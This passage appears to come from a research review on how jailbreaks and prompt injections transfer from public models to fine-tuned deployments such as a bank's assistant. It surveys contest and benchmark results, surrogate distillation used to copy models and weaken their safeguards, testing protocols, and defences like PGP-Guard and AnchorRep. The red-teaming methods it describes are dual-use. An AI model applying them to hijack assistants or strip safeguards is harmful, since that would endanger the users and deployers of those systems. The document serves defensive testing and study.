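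The researchers also tested two attackers on another benchmark, AgentDojo. The attacker trained up to GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded on 52.6 percent of single attempts against Luna on banking tasks. The attacker trained up to GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded on only 5.5 percent against Terra on the same tasks, but on 57.1 percent in tasks that used the messaging service Slack. Neither attacker had trained on banking tasks, so what the first learned from software tasks carried over to banking. Both targets were general-purpose models with access to banking tools, and neither was fine-tuned on a bank's data.

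Human-written attacks provide further evidence about what happens when the application changes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. Each entry was an email with hidden instructions that had to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for. The contestants developed their attacks on Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. When the organisers later replayed the attacks unchanged on other models, they succeeded 58 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 47 percent on GPT-5 mini and 22.8 percent on GPT-5.

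Abdelnabi and colleagues then changed the application and kept GPT-4o as the target.

| Application | Change to the attacks | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | None | 58% |
| Coding agent | None | 37% |
| File upload | A model reworded them for the new goal | 28% |
| Calendar deletion | A model reworded them for the new goal | 45% |

The coding agent was fairly similar to the original email application. It had a new system prompt and a data-analysis task, but it still read emails and had a tool for sending them. The attacks' success rate still fell by 21 points. For file upload and calendar deletion, the attacks were also reworded automatically, which may itself have weakened them. The reworded attacks weren't tested on the original email task. No one developed new attacks for the three other applications, so the figures show that success dropped but not how much of the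 drop came from transfer.

The organisers also tried reusing the contestants' methods instead of their prompts. They had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks into 12 families of technique and write 500 new attacks from the list, with no feedback from the targets. Of these, 90 (18 percent) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2 percent) on GPT-5.2. These rates are low, but a tester can use the list to generate as many new prompts as needed, whereas a defender can block a fixed set of old ones.

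### Filters and retrieved documents

The contest also shows why the best attack on a model may be a poor attack on an application built around it. In the first phase, the assistant's defences caught about 183,000 of the emails it retrieved and missed about 180,000. Of the emails they caught, 19 percent had made the model use its email tool, compared with 4 percent of those they missed. The emails that were best at controlling the model were easier to detect. An attacker trained on the model alone would learn to write that kind of email, and the defences would stop many of them.

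In the contest's harder levels, the assistant searched a mailbox for the ten most relevant emails before answering a question. An attack failed if the search didn't pick up the attacker's email. Some teams used the subject line to make their email look more relevant. Nobody would learn this skill by attacking a model without a search step.

Ordinary jailbreaks face a related problem when a model answers from retrieved documents, as a bank's assistant probably does. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval can make a model less safe, even when the model and the documents are each safe on their own. It also found that existing red-teaming methods work less well on models with retrieval. The retrieved text changes the input the attacker tuned the prompt for, and an odd suffix may also change which documents the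 search returns. A tester who sees an old attack fail on such a system could wrongly conclude that retrieval had made it safer.

Zymet and colleagues suggest training on the retrieval system itself. Their network would choose passages from the system's document collection, and the attacker model would write harmful questions that those passages could help to answer. They have not tested the idea. For a bank, this training would also give the attacker model some of the subject knowledge that a general attacker lacks.

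### Targets tuned on domain data

An attacker that succeeds on new general-purpose models won't necessarily succeed on a domain-tuned one. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini differ from GPT-5.6-Terra in their safety training and often in their developer. The bank's assistant is closely related to the model the attacker trained on, but its worst failures may involve banking prompts that the attacker would almost never write.

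*Climbing the Hill* describes only one of its six new targets, Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD, as specially fine-tuned, and the purpose of that fine-tuning was to resist prompt injection. The attacker succeeded on 49 percent of single attempts against it. The paper didn't test the same Qwen model without the fine-tuning, so its effect on transfer is unknown.

Tu and colleagues ran the closest test on domain-tuned models, using an attacker trained by supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. On subjects covered in its training, the attacker did better against LawChat and FinanceChat than against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model its training examples came from.

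But the domain models also answered more of the existing harmful prompts. Compared with those prompts, the trained attacker added 31 points on LawChat, 33 on FinanceChat and 37 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so it lost little of its effect on the domain models. Tu and colleagues didn't train an attacker directly on LawChat or FinanceChat, so their results don't show how much better one would have done.

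## How can the gap be narrowed, and what follows for testing and defence?

An attacker who can't develop an attack directly on the bank's assistant can reduce the transfer loss by developing it on a more similar model. One option is to train a surrogate on the assistant's answers to harmless questions. These answers also carry some information about how the assistant handles harmful requests, because it processes both with the same weights. To answer as the assistant does, the surrogate has to group and separate questions in much the same way, so a jailbreak that exploits how one model processes a prompt is more likely to work on the other.

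A good surrogate lowers $\Delta$, the largest difference between the two models' success rates, and so lowers the limit on the loss. But training on harmless answers can't guarantee a good surrogate, since two models could answer every harmless question alike and still refuse different requests.

### Learning from harmless answers

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's answers. Angell and colleagues tried it on three pairs of models from different developers, using only the imitated model's answers to harmless instructions. The surrogates also trained on their own refusals, so they kept some safeguards for a jailbreak to overcome.

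When Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, the similarity between their representations rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, it rose by between 0.10 and 0.12. Transfer improved in all three pairs, for both a fixed collection of jailbreaks and GCG suffixes optimised on the surrogate.

The surrogate's closer resemblance to the target may not explain all of the improvement. Angell and colleagues measured transfer using only prompts that worked strongly on the surrogate, and distillation changes which prompts those are. If the extra refusal training made the surrogate harder to jailbreak, only the strongest prompts would still qualify, and these would probably work better on any target. Training a second surrogate on the refusals alone would have tested this.

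Distillation between two sizes of Llama 3 barely changed their similarity, perhaps because models in one family already share much of their training. An attacker who knows that the bank started from Llama may therefore gain little from distillation, since the original Llama model is already similar to the bank's assistant. Distillation would be more useful to an attacker who can't get the base model.

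An attacker who has the base model can fine-tune copies of it on public data, as Tan and colleagues did for their guided attack. Using more copies improved the attack only modestly. Against the Alpaca version of Llama-2-7B, the success rate rose from 59 percent with one copy to 65 percent with two and 67 percent with three.

The surrogates didn't need to share the target's subject either. Against a version fine-tuned on programming tasks, the attack reached 76 percent with surrogates trained on general instructions and mathematics. Replacing one of the general surrogates with a programming one gave 72 percent. Keeping the training data private may therefore do little to protect a lightly fine-tuned model, although none of these datasets was as specialised as a bank's records.

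### A copy of a medical model

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) tested whether a medical model's safeguards survive copying. They made the copy by training Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of Meditron-7B's answers to harmless medical questions, for an estimated $12. They then sent harmful medical requests to Meditron, to the copy and to Llama 3 without this training. The table gives the results as percentages.

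| | Meditron-7B | Llama 3 8B | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered instead of refusing (50 requests) | 14 | 78 | 94 |
| Unsafe answers (50 requests) | 66 | 46 | 86 |
| Unsafe answers (5,000 generated requests) | 49 | 48 | 65 |

The copy gave more unsafe answers than either of the other models. This fits the earlier evidence that training on harmless answers without refusals can weaken a model's safeguards. Jahan and Sun didn't train Llama 3 on harmless answers from another source, so the result may have little to do with Meditron. They also "break" only the copy's safeguards, because copying a model doesn't change the original.

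In the first two rows of the table, Meditron supposedly refused 86 percent of the requests, yet a classifier judged 66 percent of its answers unsafe. At least 26 of the 50 answers must therefore have counted as both refusals and unsafe answers, so one of the two measures is probably unreliable.

It's also unclear how closely the copy resembles Meditron. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the copy's answers to harmless questions scored 0.416 against Meditron's, lower than untrained Llama 3's 0.495. On another, the copy scored slightly higher than Llama 3, at 0.348 compared with 0.320. The paper's discussion gives 0.5411 as the similarity between the copy and Meditron, but its results section gives that figure for the copy and Llama 3.

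An attacker needs the copy's weaknesses to predict the original's. The classifier's verdicts on the copy and on Meditron matched for 40 of the 50 plain requests, compared with 34 for untrained Llama 3 and Meditron. The totals imply that the copy gave unsafe answers to every request that drew one from Meditron, and to ten more. But the copy gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of the requests, and a model that does so will miss few failures in any model.

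Jahan and Sun tuned 100 jailbreak prompts on Meditron and found that all of them worked on the copy. They didn't test the reverse, which is what an attacker needs: whether prompts tuned on the copy work on Meditron. The copy would also be a poor place to develop such prompts, because it rarely refuses and the attacker would have few refusals to practise on.

A bank could try to stop outsiders from copying its assistant. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared ten defences and six ways of copying a model, and found that how well a defence worked depended on the copying method. Some defences look for suspicious queries or alter the answers so that a copy learns less from them. Others only help the owner recognise a copy afterwards. The benchmark scores a copy on its abilities and its resemblance to the original, so a defence could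 score well and still leave a copy good enough for finding jailbreaks.

### When generic attacks fail

A fine-tuned model can resist every generic attack a tester tries and still be easy to jailbreak. The fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B resisted PAIR and nearly all plain requests, and Tan and colleagues found that DAN, a well-known set of role-play jailbreaks, never succeeded against them. A bank that ran only these tests would have found almost nothing wrong, but the guided attack usually succeeded without any access to the models.

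Testing with a larger number of generic prompts wouldn't have solved the problem. If 100 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3 percent, but only for prompts of the same kind. A success is much more informative, since one usable harmful answer proves that the weakness exists.

### Testing the bank's assistant

The bank's own testers have the assistant's weights, so they can attack it directly without a surrogate. They also have the original Llama for comparison, and a sound test would use both models.

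| What the bank runs | On which models | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Original and assistant | Whether fine-tuning weakened refusals |
| Attacks built on the original | Original and assistant | What an outsider could achieve without access |
| Attacks built on the assistant, with the same budget | Assistant | How much more an attacker with access could achieve |
| Banking requests written by experts | Original and assistant | Whether general requests missed weaknesses in banking |

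The bank should keep the results for plain requests separate from the others, so that it doesn't mistake weakened refusals for a successful attack. It should also give both models exactly the same requests. Suppose the original answers 10 of 200 plain harmful requests and the assistant answers 22. With different requests for each model, the 95 percent interval for the 6-point rise would run from about 1 to 11 points. With the same requests, the bank can compare the models' responses to each one. If the assistant answered 16 that the original refused, and refused 4 that the original answered, the interval would narrow to about 2 to 10 points.

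The suite should test both the fine-tuned model on its own and the whole application, including its standing instructions, retrieved documents and filters. If the bank tested only the application, it couldn't tell whether a difference from the original model's results came from fine-tuning or from a filter. Testers should adapt their attacks to the application, for example by taking account of which documents its search returns. They can start with the attacks that worked best against the original model, but should then develop them further against the assistant.

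The banking experts who write requests should judge the answers too, without knowing which model or attack produced them.

Each prompt also needs several answers. When Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt, nearly one prompt in five had answers with both the lowest and the highest possible scores. The bank should therefore report the average score as well as the worst, and use the same number of answers for every model and attack.

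### Defences against a transferred attack

A defence can make an attack transfer badly without making the model harder to attack directly. Such a defence lowers $J_T(\pi_S)$, the success of the attack built on the source, but leaves $J_T(\pi_T)$, the success of the best attack on the target, unchanged, so the transfer loss rises. This helps against outsiders who have only the base model, but not against anyone who can develop an attack on the assistant itself.

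Tan and colleagues tested several defences against their guided attack. The table gives the attack's average success rate, in percent, on the fine-tuned versions of four base models.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 67.2 |
| Filter for unnatural text | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 67.2 |
| Safety reminder in the instructions | 64.8 | 73.6 | 86.0 | 62.2 |
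| Refusals added to the fine-tuning data | 66.6 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 51.6 |
| Circuit Breakers | 54.6 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| PGP-Guard | 18.2 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 23.4 |

The filter caught nothing because the guided attack produces fairly natural text. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful activations, lowered the attack's success rate by 14 to 22 points. Only PGP-Guard, Tan and colleagues' own defence, stopped most of the attacks.

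Angell and colleagues recommend separate filters that check inputs and outputs, since surrogates can expose weaknesses in any safeguard trained into the weights. A developer can also inspect and update a filter without retraining the model. Angell and colleagues didn't test such filters. A bank would need one that recognises harm in financial language.

### Moving representations apart

If attacks transfer because models represent harmful prompts in similar ways, a developer could try to make its own model represent them differently. *AnchorRep*, a defence by Wertheizer and colleagues, uses LoRA to push the defended model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of a second, unchanged model. Other parts of the training push the same representations towards refusal and are meant to keep harmless answers the same. Training needs only 30 harmful prompts, no example attacks and less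 than half an hour on one graphics processor.

The researchers tested five defended models on 2,000 GCG prompts built on 20 models. At most 1.1 percent of prompts built on other models succeeded. On Mistral, the rate had been 36 percent before the defence. The set also included 100 prompts built on each target's own model, apparently before the researchers added the defence. These prompts are the closest match to attacking the bank's assistant from the original Llama, and no more than 2 percent of them worked.

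The side effects were mostly small. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, three of the five models refused 4 to 6 percentage points more often, and the other two refused less often. On a second benchmark of this kind, Vicuna refused 12.8 points more often. General-knowledge scores fell by at most 1.5 points. Circuit Breakers did far more damage in the same study, turning 77 percent of Llama 3's answers to harmless requests into gibberish.

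Moving the representations apart may not be what stops the attacks. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed this repulsion from Mistral's training, none of the transferred attacks succeeded, even though the similarity score for harmful prompts was 0.58 instead of 0.28. For harmful prompts with a GCG suffix, the score was about 0.35 either way. Over-refusal, however, rose by 32 points without the repulsion and by 4 with it. The push towards refusal may therefore be the main reason the attacks fail, while the repulsion may somehow keep the model from refusing too much.

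Some of the reported improvement may also come from the scoring. The researchers checked the defended models' apparent failures by hand and discarded answers with no usable content, such as instructions for an invented device. The main text describes this check only for the defended models. If they didn't check the undefended models the same way, the comparison favours the defence.

*AnchorRep* also gave some protection against attackers with full access to the defended model. Across 25 pairings of five kinds of direct attack with five models, the success rate fell in 21 and rose in none. But TAP, an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language, succeeded 42 percent of the time on Llama 3, down from 50 percent. An attack on the model's internal representation of the prompt still succeeded between 40 and 88 percent of the time on the two largest models.

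A bank can't assume that the defence would stop a stronger transferred attack. In this study, Circuit Breakers held the success rate of transferred GCG prompts to 1 percent or less, but it only reduced the success rate of Tan and colleagues' guided attack on Llama-2-7B from 69.6 to 54.6 percent. *AnchorRep* has been tested only against the GCG prompts. All five models were also general-purpose, so the results don't show whether the defence would still work after fine-tuning on a bank's records.

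### A secret change to the base model

PGP-Guard secretly rearranges the base model's weights before fine-tuning, which should leave its outputs exactly the same. The attacker still builds prompts on the public version. Tan and colleagues report that this cut the guided attack's success rate from 69.6 to 18.2 percent on the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, and to between 16 and 34 percent across all eight base models.

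It's hard to see why PGP-Guard works. Part of the method reorders the hidden units in a block that computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately. For a permutation matrix $P$, it replaces $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b_1$ with $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^{\top}$. The reorderings cancel, so the block's output stays the same.

Reordering shouldn't affect fine-tuning either. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $P\theta$ the same weights in the new order, and $\ell$ the training loss. The loss doesn't depend on the order of the units, so the gradient at $P\theta$ is simply the old gradient in the new order. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

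$$P\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell(P\theta)=P\,[\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta)],$$

which is the ordinary step with the weights reordered. The same holds for every later step, and for common optimisers such as Adam. With the same data in the same sequence, the bank would end up with a model that gives the same answers, apart from rounding errors, and has the same weaknesses.

The second part of PGP-Guard could make a difference. It multiplies some attention weights by secret factors and divides the matching weights by the same factors. The outputs again stay the same, but training doesn't. If a weight $w$ becomes $aw$, its gradient shrinks by a factor of $a$. Converting the step back to the original scale divides it by $a$ again, so the effective change in $w$ is

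$$-\frac{\eta}{a^2}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

With $a=2$, the weight moves a quarter as far as it normally would, while its partner, which PGP-Guard has halved, moves four times as far. With Adam, the factors are roughly one half and two. Fine-tuning could then produce a model that the attacker's surrogates don't resemble.

This explanation has problems too. Tan and colleagues found that changing the learning rate for the whole model barely affected the guided attack. Models fine-tuned with and without PGP-Guard also had almost the same loss on harmless test data, and they scored 29.3 and 28.3 percent on school mathematics. If the scaling had greatly changed the training, the loss or the scores would probably have differed more.

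Alternatively, the transformation may change the outputs after all. Llama's attention rotates pairs of query and key values to keep track of word positions, a step the paper's equations omit. The secret factors cancel only if both values in a pair get the same factor. If the two values got different factors, the protected model would already differ from the public one before fine-tuning.

Tan and colleagues say that fine-tuning starts from a different "representational basis", but in their equations the transformation changes only values inside each block, not the outputs that the guided attack uses. Two tests missing from the paper would help to show where the protection comes from. One is to apply the reordering and the scaling separately. The other is to attack the transformed model before fine-tuning, when the success rate should still be the 87 percent reported for the original Llama-2-7B.

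The only test against an attacker who adapts to PGP-Guard is also weak. The attacker guessed the secret transformation at random, applied it to the base model and fine-tuned a surrogate from the result. The best of ten guesses gave an average success rate of 29.9 percent across three base models, compared with 25.3 percent for the ordinary attack. Ten guesses are very few for so many possible transformations. The study didn't test an attacker who can query the protected model, which any customer of the bank could do through the chat window. A bank shouldn't rely on PGP-Guard until someone explains the effect and reproduces it under stronger attacks.

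### Hiding the base model's identity

The bank could also keep secret which model it fine-tuned. This would hinder GCG much more than the guided attack, which often works even when built on a different base model.

The bank may also find it hard to keep its base model secret. Tan and colleagues note that companies such as Replit and Phind have announced which open models they used, and cite research that identified a model's base with over 90 percent accuracy from queries alone. An attacker could also skip identification and try prompts built on each of the most popular open models. Secrecy might slow such an attacker, but it would also make it harder for outside testers to warn the bank when someone finds a new weakness in its base model.
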